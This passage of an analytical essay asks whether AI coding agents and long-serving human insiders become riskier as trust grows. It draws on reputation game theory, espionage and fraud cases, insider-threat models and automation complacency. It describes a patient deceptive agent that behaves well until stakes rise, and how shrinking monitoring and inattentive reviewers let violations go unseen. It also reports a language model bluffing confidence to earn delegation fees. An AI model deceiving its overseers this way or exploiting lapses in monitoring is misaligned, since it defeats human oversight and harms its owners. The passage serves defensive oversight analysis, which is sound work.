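Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, show how little doubt such a strategy needs to work. In their example, a chain store faces a series of possible competitors. If one enters, the chain can fight it at a loss or give way. In the last round a normal chain would give way, since it has no later competitor to impress. The second-to-last competitor can work this out and enters too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier competitor, back to the first. With full information, the chain never fights and has no reputation to protect.

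Kreps and Wilson then add a small probability that the chain is tough, meaning that it prefers fighting. A normal chain now has a reason to fight early on, because giving way once would reveal that it isn't tough. In their illustration, even if competitors see only a one-in-1,000 chance that the chain is tough, they stay out whenever more than ten rounds remain. A normal chain starts to give way only near the end, when there are few rounds left in which its reputation could be useful.

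Salonen and Wiberg apply the same mathematics to hiring, which is closer to the owner's problem. A board can hire a safe candidate, worth 0.5 a round, or a more effective one, worth 1 in each round they behave well and 0 in each round they don't. The board gives the effective candidate a one-in-three chance of being reliable, so for a single round it would choose the safe one. Over five rounds, it hires the effective candidate, who behaves well for the first three rounds even if unreliable. An unreliable candidate misbehaves half the time in the fourth round and always in the fifth.

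After three perfect rounds, the board still thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the candidate is reliable. Both types would have behaved identically, so the board has learned nothing from the record about which one it hired. A good fourth round would raise the probability, but only to one half. The board has still benefited, because each of the three rounds was worth 1 to it instead of 0.5. Salonen and Wiberg remark that the board should be happy not to know the candidate's true type, because certainty that the person was unreliable would have ended the cooperation.

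The deceiver in these models can also build trust by appearing ignorant or harmless. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) study a spy who may have secret information about a target and holds off using it so that the target acts more openly. They write that in the earlier literature, the deceiver usually builds trust for a period and then exploits it, which destroys the trust.

#### Starting small

If deceivers wait for higher stakes, whoever sets the stakes can exploit this. *Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson, 1999) models two partners who are unsure of each other. They set the stakes jointly, and each decides whether to cooperate or betray. The stakes start small and rise as the partners learn about each other. *Starting small in project choice* (Hua and Watson, 2022) adapts the idea to a manager and a new employee. The manager alone sets the size of each project, and some employees are certain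 to betray the manager eventually. Small early projects may draw out the betrayal while it does little harm, but if the projects grow too fast, a bad employee will do better by waiting.

The speed limit can be low. In an invented example using their model, an agent values one betrayal at 30 times one period of honest work at the same stakes, and values a reward next period at 95% of the same reward now. If the stakes rise by more than about 2% a period, this agent gains by waiting at least one more period before betraying. It would behave well for up to 64 periods in order to betray at stakes ten times higher. If a period is a week, that is more than a year of good behaviour, while the Cloud Security Alliance's ladder takes an agent from the bottom level to the top in as little as 14 weeks.

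Experiments with people offer some support for moderate steps. In *Starting Small*, Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson had people play two rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate than if they betray each other. They assumed that some people cooperate on principle as long as the other player is likely enough to do the same. Raising the stakes in the second round, but not by too much, could then increase cooperation, and when players could divide the stakes between the rounds themselves, they did this.

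#### Where the models fit AI agents badly

Kreps and Wilson assume that everyone knows how many rounds remain, that the chain's type never changes, and that every competitor sees every earlier move. A coding agent usually doesn't know which task will be its last, so it has no obvious final round in which to exploit its reputation. Its type can also change if the company installs a new version of the underlying model or an attacker hijacks it. And the engineer doesn't see every move, so a deceptive agent can commit small violations that go unnoticed and keep its reputation.

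Sobel's enemy has fixed motives and cares about the future. But an agent may have no lasting aim, or may be unable to carry a plan from one task to the next, and it would then have little reason to build a reputation. Kreps and Wilson's results suggest that building one requires patience. If the chain cares too little about future rounds, it gives way to the first competitor that enters. An impatient deceiver would likewise betray early, while the stakes are low.

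A company sets an agent's access alone, like the manager in Hua and Watson's model and unlike the partners in Watson's, who choose the stakes together. A more serious difference is that a betrayal ends the relationship in Hua and Watson's model. Starting small separates good employees from bad ones there because the bad ones reveal themselves. If a company doesn't notice the betrayal, an agent can misbehave on a small project and still move up to a larger one.

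Arghal and colleagues tested directly how a language model plays a reputation game. They gave the model the role of an agent that earns a fee whenever the user delegates a task, and told it its true chance of success each time. It bluffed, claiming high confidence, on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. In their theory, a strategic agent should bluff every time in some conditions and hold back in others to protect its reputation. The model bluffed less than predicted when bluffing every time would have been profitable, and behaved as if its reputation were fragile even when it was secure. It clearly responded to the incentives, but it was a worse strategist than the patient deceiver in the theory. This is mildly reassuring about that model, but is little evidence about a more capable one.

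The theories also differ on whether a good reputation makes betrayal more likely, which matters for the strong form of the thesis, that longer trust by itself calls for more scrutiny. In Sobel's model, as Aperjis and colleagues summarise it, an enemy with a better reputation is less likely to lie. In their own model, where everyone has the same morals and only the temptation varies, people with fewer black marks are more likely to betray because they can risk another mark. That result depends on the company tolerating some violations. If a single violation ends the agent's access, even an agent with a clean record can't risk one without risking its access. So the models give good reasons to worry about rising stakes, but they don't show that an agent becomes more dangerous merely because time has passed.

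### What a record is still worth

An obvious objection to these arguments is that if a trustworthy agent and a perfect deceiver would produce the same record, then no record could ever count as evidence, and no company could reasonably trust any person or machine.

The objection applies to perfect deceivers, but they are not the only risk. Most failures of coding agents today look more like honest mistakes or crude shortcuts, and a well-observed record is good evidence about both. Even among agents that would betray their owners, a record that includes real opportunities to do so exposes the impatient ones. In the earlier example, such a record cut the owner's suspicion about fiftyfold.

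The owner can also split that 2% suspicion in two. Say there is a 1.9% chance that the agent is an ordinary opportunist, which takes half its openings, and a 0.1% chance that it is a patient deceiver, which ignores every opening until the stakes are very high. After 10,000 clean tasks with about ten openings, the first probability has fallen to about 0.04%, while the second is still 0.1%. The total has dropped from 2% to about 0.14%, which is a legitimate reason to trust the agent more. But the patient deceiver's share of the risk has risen from a twentieth to about three quarters.

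More openings of the same size would barely reduce the remaining doubt. Larger ones might, and a company can plant them instead of waiting for them to occur, but this works only if the agent can't tell them from real ones. Raising the stakes slowly also helps with any deceiver that isn't infinitely patient. Watson's later *Starting Small and Commitment* shows that two trustworthy partners can reach cooperation this way however pessimistic they are about each other at the start, so building a record can be worthwhile even when initial distrust is deep.

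The owner should therefore give the record weight in proportion to how much it lowers the probability of betrayal. A drop from 2% to 0.14% is roughly a fifteenfold reduction, which could justify letting the agent handle stakes about fifteen times higher at the same expected loss. But moving the agent from the test copy to production raises the stakes a thousandfold.

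## Long-serving insiders: the cases and the numbers

Models of reputation show that people can gain by betraying someone after years of good behaviour, but not how often they do it or whether the employers they betrayed had relaxed because of their long service. Robert Hanssen's FBI career is unusually well documented on the second point. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003) draws on more than 368,000 pages of records and over 200 interviews, and the investigators questioned Hanssen at length.

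### Robert Hanssen's 25 years at the FBI

Hanssen joined the FBI in January 1976 and began spying for the Soviet Union less than four years later, in November 1979. He had transferred to Soviet counterintelligence work in New York only eight months before he began spying. Before the transfer, while on a criminal squad, he spent hours in a closed file room reading about Soviet espionage and worked out who some of the FBI's most important Soviet sources were. Nobody restricted or monitored access to the room.

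Hanssen spied in three periods. From 1979 to 1981 he sold information to the GRU, Soviet military intelligence, for at least $21,000 and exposed a long-standing FBI source inside it. He stopped after his wife caught him with a message from the GRU. Over the next few years, jobs at FBI headquarters gave him access to the bureau's most sensitive sources and technical operations against the Soviet Union. In October 1985 he volunteered to the KGB, and by the end of 1991 he had handed over thousands of pages of classified documents, including American strategies for nuclear war. The KGB paid him at least $500,000 in cash. His information contributed to the execution of at least three sources, although Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who was also spying for Moscow, had already named two of them. He resumed spying in 1999, this time taking most of his material from the FBI's computer system. The FBI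 arrested him in February 2001, two months before he had to retire.

The first two periods are useful to compare because Hanssen had the same employer in both but far more access in the second. The Inspector General judged the first period less damaging than the later ones, and thought Hanssen probably went back to spying in 1985 partly because he had got away with it before and could now charge much more for what he knew. Wider access therefore seems to have increased the temptation as well as the harm. But Hanssen took a small opportunity early on, undetected, whereas the patient deceiver in the economic models behaves well until the stakes are high.

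In 25 years the FBI never asked Hanssen to take a polygraph (lie detector) test or fill in a financial disclosure form. He told investigators that meaningful financial disclosure would have deterred him more than any other measure. He had deposited thousands of dollars of KGB cash in a savings account in his own name, at a bank one block from FBI headquarters. The bureau reinvestigated his background once, in 1996, after he had worked there for 20 years. The background investigators couldn't see his personnel file, security file or credit reports. They didn't interview him, and spoke mainly to references he had supplied. Some warning signs came up anyway, but nobody resolved them.

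From 1995 Hanssen spent six years on loan to the State Department. The job took a few hours a day, nobody supervised him, and nobody ever wrote him a performance evaluation. His computer was connected to the FBI's case system, where he ran thousands of improper searches, including for his own name and address to check whether he was under investigation. The system could keep an audit trail of those searches, but the FBI reviewed audit trails only after someone made an allegation.

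The evidence suggests that the FBI failed to check on Hanssen mostly because of lax rules for all staff and neglect of him in particular, rather than because he had earned its trust. The bureau relied on the loyalty of all its employees, and a colleague with two years' service would also have faced no routine polygraph, financial disclosure or audit of computer searches. Hanssen's six years without an evaluation began after he had failed as a manager and his superiors wanted him out of the way. They then largely forgot about him. The clearest exception is the lack of repeat background checks, which matter only for employees who stay, so omitting them does more damage the longer someone serves.

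#### A file cleaner than the conduct

Hanssen's record looked clean because nobody wrote down the warning signs. In the late 1980s he disclosed sensitive information to a Soviet defector he was debriefing. His colleagues decided they couldn't trust him with such material and informally tried to keep it from him. A supervisor heard about the breach but didn't document it. In 1990 Hanssen's brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, told a supervisor that Hanssen's wife had found $5,000 in unexplained cash, but the supervisor dismissed his concerns. A few years later Hanssen broke into his colleagues' computers, then reported it as if he were pointing out a security flaw. While he was at the State Department, FBI technicians found that he had tried to install password-cracking software. He said he needed it to connect a colour printer, and he faced no consequences.

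The Inspector General found that none of Robert Hanssen's security breaches were recorded in his personnel or security file. The files showed average to favourable evaluations and no sign of a problem with how he handled secrets. The Inspector General acknowledged that the breaches didn't prove he was a spy, but they did show that he was unfit to have access to secrets. The FBI could have removed that access without deciding whether he was loyal.

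This makes the detection rate in the earlier formulas harder to estimate than it looks. A violation appears in an employee's record only if somebody notices it, reports it and writes it down. If colleagues notice half of an employee's violations and report a fifth of those, and supervisors record a tenth of the reports, only one violation in 100 will reach the file. An employer who considers only the first step will overestimate the detection rate by a factor of 50.

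### Other insiders, long-serving and new

Aldrich Ames had worked for the CIA for more than 20 years when he began selling secrets in 1985. The CIA, unlike the FBI, used polygraphs, but Ames passed them (Bunn and Sagan, 2014, *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*). A joint CIA and FBI team later obtained compelling evidence against him, yet its March 1993 report listed him only as one of 40 CIA employees with access to the operations that Moscow had uncovered. He was arrested in 1994. Neither the polygraph's failure nor the team's failure to follow up on its own evidence clearly depended on how long he had served.

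The same report contained no comparable list of FBI employees. When the FBI searched for a second spy, who turned out to be Hanssen, it spent years investigating an innocent CIA officer and never opened even a preliminary inquiry into any of its own staff. The FBI misplaced its trust in its staff because they belonged to the FBI, so a new agent would have had the same protection. Bunn and Sagan consider this mistake common in organisations that see their staff as a carefully screened elite, where managers accept that insiders are dangerous but assume the dangerous ones work elsewhere.

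Ana Montes had no initial period of loyalty. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) describes how a fellow graduate student recruited her for Cuba in 1984. The two women travelled secretly to Cuba in March 1985 for training, which included practice polygraphs. Montes then rose to become the top official on Cuba at the Defense Intelligence Agency, the US military's intelligence service, and reported to Havana until her arrest in September 2001. The initial screening failed, and tenure cannot have caused that. But tenure raised the stakes, because each promotion gave Cuba a better source.

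Leonid Smirnov is closer to the popular picture of a trusted employee who begins to steal. He had worked for many years at the Luch Production Association, a nuclear facility in Podolsk, Russia, when he stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 1992. Bunn and Sagan use him as an example of someone who gave no sign of being untrustworthy until long after he was hired, so a better background check would have achieved little. The facility needed controls on the uranium that worked even against people its managers trusted. It is unclear whether its existing controls were weaker for Smirnov than for a new colleague, so his case shows that long service doesn't guarantee trustworthiness, but not that long service caused the security lapse.

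The murder of Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, offers a nearly direct comparison between a long-serving insider and a new one. In June 1984 she sent forces against Sikh separatists who had occupied the Golden Temple in Amritsar. Officials then suggested moving her Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter of her compound. This would have excluded loyal men too, and Gandhi refused because she thought it would destroy her claim to lead a secular country. On October 31 two of the guards killed her. Beant Singh was a long-standing bodyguard and her personal favourite, while Satwant Singh had only recently joined. Her affection for Beant Singh may have made it easier to refuse, but it can't explain why Satwant Singh was there.

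Ahmed Wali Karzai, a powerful regional official and the brother of Afghanistan's president, was killed in 2011 by his principal security guard, who had worked with the family for seven years. Tenure is a more plausible cause in this case, because the guard had become a confidant as well as an employee. Bunn and Sagan warn of this halo effect, in which managers assume that someone they like must also be trustworthy. But bodyguards are a special case. From their first day, they carry weapons near the person they protect, so their access hardly needs to grow for a betrayal to be fatal.

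Long service wasn't necessary for one of the largest leaks in American history either. Edward Snowden had worked for Booz Allen Hamilton, a contractor to the National Security Agency (NSA), for less than three months when newspapers began publishing the agency's secrets in June 2013. The limit on what one technician could copy and carry away failed, and it would have failed just as badly with a technician who had served for 20 years. However, Snowden had worked in and around American intelligence since the mid-2000s and had started copying documents in an earlier contracting job, so his tenure was either less than three months or several years, depending on whether one counts from when he joined his last employer or when he got his first clearance.

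These cases can't be used to estimate a rate of betrayal, because Bunn and Sagan collected serious security failures, not examples of guards who served loyally for 30 years. The cases do show that long service doesn't make someone safe. To find out whether long-serving insiders are more dangerous than newcomers, we need to compare how often each group betrays its organization and how much harm it does. The best figures on this concern fraud.

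### What fraud costs by length of service

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) surveys its members every two years about frauds people committed against their employers. *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. The last column below is calculated from the number of cases and the average loss in each group, which ACFE adjusted to limit the effect of extreme cases.

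| Time with the employer | Share of cases | A quarter of losses were below | Median loss | A quarter of losses were above | Average loss | Share of all losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 10% | $10,000 | $50,000 | $240,000 | $674,000 | 5% |
| 1–5 years | 45% | $20,000 | $100,000 | $494,000 | $1,042,000 | 32% |
| 6–10 years | 23% | $30,000 | $138,000 | $984,000 | $1,870,000 | 29% |
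| Over 10 years | 21% | $32,000 | $200,000 | $1,100,000 | $2,380,000 | 34% |

The median loss from fraud is four times higher for people with more than ten years' service than for those in their first year. The longest-serving group committed about a fifth of the frauds and caused about a third of the losses. But tenure is a poor guide to how much a particular fraud will cost, because losses in the two groups overlap a great deal. A quarter of first-year frauds cost more than $240,000, which is above the median for the longest-serving group, and a quarter of the longest-serving group's frauds cost less than $32,000.

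Seniority could explain much of the link between tenure and losses. People who stay are more likely to become managers, and managers can approve larger payments. The median loss was $50,000 for ordinary employees, $125,000 for managers and $475,000 for owners and executives, a wider range than across lengths of tenure.

The averages allow a rough test of whether rank alone explains the differences in losses by tenure. Frauds by ordinary employees cost $890,000 on average, the lowest of the three ranks. If tenure made no difference within a rank, first-year frauds would average at least that much, even if every newcomer in the sample were an ordinary employee. They averaged $674,000. This suggests that tenure has some effect of its own, but the evidence is weak, because a few very large cases can shift the average for a group of 212. Rank alone could account for the $2.38 million average among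 the longest-serving fraudsters if at least two-fifths of them were owners or executives, which is quite possible.

Whether seniority undermines the argument for caution depends on the form of the thesis. The ACFE figures provide little support for the strong form, which holds that time itself adds danger. They fit the moderate form much better. If long service leads to promotion, and promotion brings access that makes frauds larger, then tenure adds danger through seniority.

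Part of the gap may also exist because longer-serving employees had more time to steal. The typical fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it, and frauds by owners and executives typically lasted 23 months. If examiners measured tenure up to the point of discovery, a fraudster in the under-one-year group could have been stealing for a year at most, while a veteran might have been stealing for five.

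### Are long-serving employees more likely to commit fraud?

ACFE notes that most frauds come from people with less than about five years' service, but this doesn't show that veterans pose less risk, because most workforces also contain many people that new. Calculating the risk per employee requires the number of honest people in each group, which a survey of frauds can't provide.

The fraud risk per person depends on how many staff are in each tenure group, which a simple model can estimate. Suppose a company hires at a steady pace and a fixed share of its staff, q, leaves each year regardless of tenure. People in their first year then make up a share q of the workforce, and people with more than ten years' service make up (1 − q)^10. If 15% leave each year, the four groups in the ACFE table, from shortest to longest service, make up about 15%, 41%, 25% and 20% of the staff. Their shares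 of fraud cases were close to this, at 10%, 45%, 23% and 21%, so in that company the risk per person would barely change with tenure after the first year.

The next table shows each group's share of fraud cases divided by its share of the workforce, at three rates of turnover. A value of 1 means average risk.

| Staff leaving each year | Under 1 year | 1–5 years | 6–10 years | Over 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
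| 10% | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 15% | 0.7 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 25% | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 3.7 |

The same fraud data could mean that long-serving employees are the safest people in a company or by far the most dangerous, depending on how quickly their colleagues leave. The defrauded organizations in the survey range from small businesses to governments, and their staff turnover presumably varies just as widely.

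The conclusion about expected losses is less fragile. With 10% turnover, someone with over ten years' service is 0.6 times as likely to commit fraud as someone in their first year, but the average fraud costs 3.5 times as much, so the expected loss per person is about twice as high. With faster turnover, the gap is wider. Even if long service is a sign of honesty, an employer could still expect to lose more from each veteran than from each new recruit.

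### Which frauds reach the survey

The sample behind this calculation is skewed toward large frauds, because ACFE asked each examiner to describe only the largest one they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. About 29% of respondents had investigated more than 20 cases in the previous two years, so the survey leaves out many smaller ones. If veterans tend to commit larger frauds, the survey overrepresents them, and their share of all investigated frauds is probably below 21%.

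A more awkward problem is that examiners can describe only the frauds somebody detected. Suppose newcomers and veterans each commit 60 thefts of $20,000 and 40 of $200,000. The company catches 80% of the newcomers' thefts whatever their size, which gives 48 small cases and 32 large ones, with a median loss of $20,000. It watches the veterans less closely and catches only 10% of their small thefts but still 80% of their large ones, which gives 6 small cases and 32 large ones, with a median loss of $200,000. The veterans' frauds appear ten times as costly even though the two groups behaved identically.

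If something like this is happening, the rise in losses with tenure partly reflects weak monitoring. Employers would still have reason to worry. In the example, 54 of the veterans' 60 small thefts go unnoticed, and each was a chance to stop the thief before a larger one. This would also fit the trust trap, in which employers who monitor less find fewer problems and so become more trusting. But the figures would exaggerate how much the veterans themselves differ from newer employees.

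#### What a clean background predicts

The survey also shows that a clean past does little to rule out fraud. Employers had run a background check on 64% of the perpetrators before hiring them, and 88% of those checks found nothing worrying. Of all perpetrators, 88% had never been charged with or convicted of fraud, 6% had been charged but not convicted, and 4% had been convicted.

A bad record can be strong evidence even where a clean one is weak. Suppose 99% of honest employees have never faced a fraud charge. Having no charge then lowers the odds that someone is a fraudster by only about 11%, because most fraudsters have none either. A charge or conviction raises the odds tenfold, since about 10% of fraudsters have one but only 1% of honest staff do. Effective background checks also partly explain the 88% figure. If employers turn away most applicants with fraud convictions, those people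 have no chance to defraud them, and the fraudsters who remain will mostly have clean records.

The pattern is similar for internal discipline. ACFE found that 85% of perpetrators had never been punished or dismissed for fraud-related conduct. Of those who had, about two-thirds had been disciplined by the organisation they went on to defraud, some of them by an earlier employer as well. Those organisations had a record of earlier misconduct, which the FBI did not have for Hanssen, yet the person was still in a position to steal.

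Examiners also reported that 84% of the fraudsters had shown at least one behavioural warning sign, most often living beyond their means. But they were looking back at people they already knew to be guilty, and the survey has no count of honest colleagues who were divorced, in debt or unwilling to share their duties. Without that comparison, an employer can't use the 84% to judge how much suspicion such a sign deserves.

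### When betrayal begins

The best public evidence on the age at which people begin spying is Herbig's study of 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences, drawn from a database at PERSEREC, a Defense Department research centre. Among those who began between 1947 and 1979, 24% were 40 or older when they started. The share was the same for those who began in the 1980s, but rose to 51% for those who began between 1990 and 2015. The share under 30 fell from 56% in the 1980s to 16% between 1990 and 2015.

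Age is a poor measure of tenure, so that may not be a shift from young recruits to trusted veterans. Benjamin Bishop was 59 when he met the Chinese student to whom he later gave defence secrets. He had long military experience, but he had recently retired from the army and was fairly new to the job he betrayed, as a contractor at US Pacific Command. Many others held no formal position of trust. Of those who began spying after 1990, 43% had no security clearance when they started, and some of them relied on an accomplice who had one.

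A second PERSEREC study, *The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019), found a younger group. It examined 83 people convicted of taking Defense Department material without permission. Their median age when they started was 35, and more than a third were in their twenties. Jaros and colleagues write that people rarely join an organisation intending to harm it, and usually change over time. If that is right, Montes is the exception, and screening at hiring will miss most future offenders because there is nothing yet to find. The danger doesn't necessarily grow each year, though, because a person could change after a divorce, a debt or a demotion in their second year as easily as in their twentieth.

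Recorded spying careers have become shorter, but this may be partly because the most successful recent spies haven't been identified yet. In Herbig's data, 37% of the earliest group spied for five years or more, compared with 26% of those who began in the 1980s and 18% of those who began after 1990. She considers this heartening for counterintelligence. Jaros and colleagues also found that most of their offenders lasted less than two years. But both studies could include only people whom the authorities had identified. Someone who began in 2008 and spied for 20 years couldn't appear in a study that ended in 2015. Marta Velazquez, who recruited Montes, had been a Cuban agent since 1983, and the US government made the case against her public only in 2013.

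The wait can be even longer. Robert Lipka was arrested in 1996, 30 years after he left the NSA and 22 years after his last contact with Soviet intelligence, according to *How Spies Are Caught*, a guide on Military.com. The guide lists four main ways spies are caught: an American source inside the foreign intelligence service, routine counterintelligence monitoring, a tip from a friend or spouse, and the spy's own mistakes. Three of the four depend heavily on luck, so the spies in these databases are probably not representative of all spies. Longer follow-up would help, but the Defense Department closed PERSEREC in October 2024, according to the Office of People Analytics' *Personnel Security* page.

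Event-history analysis is the right tool for finding out whether risk rises with tenure. A researcher follows a group of employees from the day they join and, for each year of service, divides the number who first offend by the number who are still there and have not yet offended. If 10,000 people reach their third year and five of them offend during it, the risk for that year is 0.05%. If 2,000 of them reach their fifteenth year and one offends, the risk is again 0.05%, even though there are five times as many cases in the third year. The studies by Herbig and by Jaros and colleagues show how many people first offended in each year of service, at least for those who were caught. They don't show how many employees reached that year without offending, because both studies included only offenders.

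## How scrutiny falls as trust grows

Even a good event-history study of insiders would also need data on how closely the employer was watching in each year of service. If scrutiny falls with tenure, a low rate of recorded offences among veterans could mean that they behave well or that nobody is checking. Few employers record how closely they watch their staff, but there is a well-developed theory of why scrutiny would fall, and some recent data on how people supervise AI agents as they get used to them.

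### The trust trap

The theory comes mainly from CERT, a security research group at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, and its partners. In February 2004 the institute hosted a workshop where security researchers, psychologists and modellers spent about two days mapping how insider attacks develop. *Preliminary System Dynamics Maps of the Insider Cyber-threat Problem*, by Andersen, Cappelli and colleagues, presents the maps and describes them as unfinished. The participants worked from their own expertise and six publicised cases. CERT had data on many more attacks, but secrecy agreements stopped it from sharing that data with the outside modellers.

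One of the six cases involved Tim Lloyd, who had worked for a company called Omega for 11 years. As Omega grew, Lloyd went from being its technical authority to an ordinary team member. His managers reprimanded him twice, but they saw his behaviour as a problem of workplace atmosphere and missed the security threat. He moved the company's programs onto a single server and tested a logic bomb, which is hidden code that does damage when some condition is met. Three weeks after Omega fired him, the bomb deleted more than a thousand programs, at a cost of about $10 million. An earlier model of this case contained a simple loop in which management made little effort to detect problems, so it perceived little risk and saw no reason to make more effort.

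*Modeling the Emergence of Insider Threat Vulnerabilities* (Martinez-Moyano, Rich and colleagues, 2006) describes a computer simulation of three feedback loops. In the detection trap, an employer with poor detection notices few precursors to an attack, concludes that the risk is low and invests less in security, which makes detection worse. In the trust trap, finding few precursors also makes managers trust their staff more, so they perceive less risk and again invest less. In the third loop, unobserved emboldening, an insider whose small violations go unnoticed learns that the chance of getting caught is low, tries more of them, and may eventually attack.

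The first two loops can also run in reverse. An employer that detects a lot becomes more suspicious, invests more in detection, and finds still more. The theory therefore predicts that scrutiny will fall only where detection is poor to begin with, which is also where a fall is hardest to notice.

*Comparing Insider IT Sabotage and Espionage* (Band, Cappelli and colleagues, 2006) describes a case in which the lead developer of a critical application kept the only copy of its source code. His managers didn't ask for backups because they thought that asking would show distrust, and he refused to document the software when they asked him to. This went on for several years, until the project's manager retired and the new management demanded copies. A month after learning that he faced demotion, the developer wiped his laptop and quit. Police found an encrypted copy at his home more than two months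 later, and it took another four months to get the passphrase from him.

Managers often have good reasons to trust people. Moore, Cappelli and Trzeciak (2008), in *The “Big Picture” of Insider IT Sabotage Across U.S. Critical Infrastructures*, point out that trust can improve morale and productivity. They also note that monitoring may erode because managers have other priorities. So when monitoring falls over the years, trust may not be the cause.

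The trap also depends on the manager looking at the number of problems found instead of the rate, which is an avoidable mistake. Suppose an auditor checks 100 of an employee's transactions and finds ten problems, then checks only 50 the following year and finds five. The number of problems has halved, but the rate is still 10%. The trap is harder to avoid when problems are rare. If the auditor finds nothing in 100 checks and then nothing in 50, the rate is zero both times, and the two results look equally good in a report even though the second is weaker evidence.

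### How far the cases support it

The simulation reproduces the trap. Its defenders score each event for suspicion and act if the score passes a threshold. When they notice nothing bad, they raise the threshold. Meanwhile, the insider tests the system until an attack seems likely enough to succeed, then attacks. The defenders notice the attacks and lower the threshold again. Security technology keeps pace with outside attackers throughout, so the change in protection comes from how people behave.

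However, Martinez-Moyano and colleagues chose the settings of this run to match the behaviour they had seen in real cases, so the match shows that the theory is coherent but doesn't test it. They modelled only long-term fraud and left checking the model against specific organisations to future research.

Band and colleagues place their models in the middle of a scale, borrowed from the systems researcher Dennis Meadows, that runs from precise forecasts, such as when and where the next attack will happen, to philosophical speculation. Such models can suggest whether background checks would reduce a bank's fraud losses, but not by how much. Similarly, the trust trap can suggest that less monitoring will lead to more misplaced trust, but not how many years that takes.

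The evidence comes from 30 cases of sabotage and nine of espionage. In 27 of the 28 sabotage cases with enough information, the employer had missed technical warning signs, such as secret accounts that the saboteur had set up for later use. In every espionage case with enough information, an audit could have shown that the spy was looking at material improperly. Hanssen's audit trails, for example, went unread.

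These high proportions are close to what anyone would find in a collection of successful attacks, because when an employer spots a secret account and closes it, there is usually no sabotage for researchers to study. The trust trap also requires monitoring to have weakened as trust grew, and missed signs show only that it was weak at the time. Testing for that decline would require yearly records of how much each employer monitored its staff, including employers whose staff never attacked them. Band and colleagues didn't have these records, and recommended further research on how common the risk factors are.

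Coding the cases involves some judgment too. Moore and colleagues, also using 30 sabotage cases from the same project, reported that 87% of saboteurs had undetected technical precursors, compared with 96% (27 out of 28) in the other analysis. They warn that such comparisons can't support confident generalisations, and that their proposed countermeasures rest on expert opinion because the cases rarely contained data on what worked.

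The sabotage cases also fit the theory less well than the espionage cases. In the 2008 analysis, 97% of the saboteurs had worried a supervisor or colleague before they attacked. In the larger collection of 49 cases from which the 30 came, 59% were already former employees. Many of these employers had plainly stopped trusting the person. Their mistake was that when someone's conduct worried them, they didn't check what that person was doing on the computer system.

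The best evidence that scrutiny falls with tenure is an anonymous case described by Band and colleagues, whose details match Tim Lloyd's almost exactly. The employee's immediate supervisor wanted to dismiss him, but the owners refused. Management also declined to monitor his technical activities, which the researchers attribute to his many years at the company and his friendship with senior managers. This is direct evidence that long service weakened scrutiny, but it comes from only one company.

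### What happens if monitoring shrinks

Nobody has measured how fast monitoring typically decays, so this example uses invented numbers. An insider commits one precursor a month, and the employer has a 50% chance of catching each one. The insider's chance of going a year undetected is 0.5^12, or about 0.02%.

Now suppose that the employer cuts its monitoring by 10% after every month in which it finds nothing. The chance of catching the precursor is 50% in the first month, 45% in the second and 40.5% in the third, and by the twelfth it has fallen to about 16%. The chance of an unseen year is now:

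(1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.45) × (1 − 0.405) × … × (1 − 0.157) ≈ 1.2%

That is still small, but about 50 times higher than before. With steady monitoring, the employer eventually catches every insider who keeps committing precursors, but if monitoring keeps shrinking, nearly a quarter of those who get through the first year escape for good.

If an employer monitors an insider 10% less each month, the total amount of monitoring is limited, however long the insider stays. Counting the first month as 1, the total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which never exceeds 10. Over 30 years, the employer would do no more monitoring than it would have done in ten months at the original level.

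The result is much worse if monitoring is weak at the start:

| Chance of catching the first precursor | Unseen after a year, steady monitoring | Unseen after a year, shrinking monitoring | Never caught, shrinking monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.02% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 7% | 21% | 12% |
| 10% | 28% | 48% | 36% |

Reducing monitoring over time also limits what a clean record can prove. At the employer in the first row, an insider with a 50% chance of committing a precursor in any given month has about a 7% chance of never getting caught, however long they stay. That is above the usual 5% threshold, so even an endless clean record couldn't rule out an employee who breaks the rules about every other month.

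If reduced monitoring emboldens the insider to commit more precursors, the employer has more chances to catch one. An increase in precursors of about 11% a month would cancel the 10% cut in monitoring. But an emboldened insider may also move on to an attack, as in the simulation, and then the employer's next chance to notice comes after the damage has begun.

The example gives some support to the strong form of the thesis, that longer trust by itself calls for closer scrutiny, because the danger grows with time even though the insider's access and behaviour stay the same. But that danger comes entirely from the employer's cuts to monitoring. The remedy is to restore the monitoring a newcomer would get, and the example gives no reason to watch a veteran more closely than that.

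### Reviewers who are present but not attentive

In CERT's models, scrutiny falls because managers cut it. It can also fall with no change in the budget or the rules, if the person doing the checking stops paying attention. Psychologists use the term "automation complacency" for failing to monitor a machine properly because it usually works.

In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh used a simple flight simulator to show that people can catch fewer of an automated system's misses when its reliability is constant. The 40 participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system watched for engine faults, and they had to catch any faults it missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. In the first of two experiments, people with the constant system caught about 33% of the faults it missed,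 compared with 82% for those with the changing one. The difference emerged after about 20 minutes. People watched for faults very well when that was their only task.

The last result matters for the owner of the coding agent because an engineer who reviews the agent's changes between other jobs is in much the same position as a participant who also had to steer. The engineer might catch far more problems if reviewing were their only job at the time.

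People are also more likely to miss something when it is rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that much of this effect disappeared in a similar task if people could correct their last answer, which suggests that they had often seen the target but had already pressed the usual button. An engineer reviewing an agent's commands may likewise approve one that deletes a database, notice the mistake a moment later, and be unable to undo it.

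A very good agent makes both problems worse. It behaves consistently and rarely fails seriously, so its reviewer works in nearly the worst conditions for catching a serious failure.

#### False alarms at Y-12

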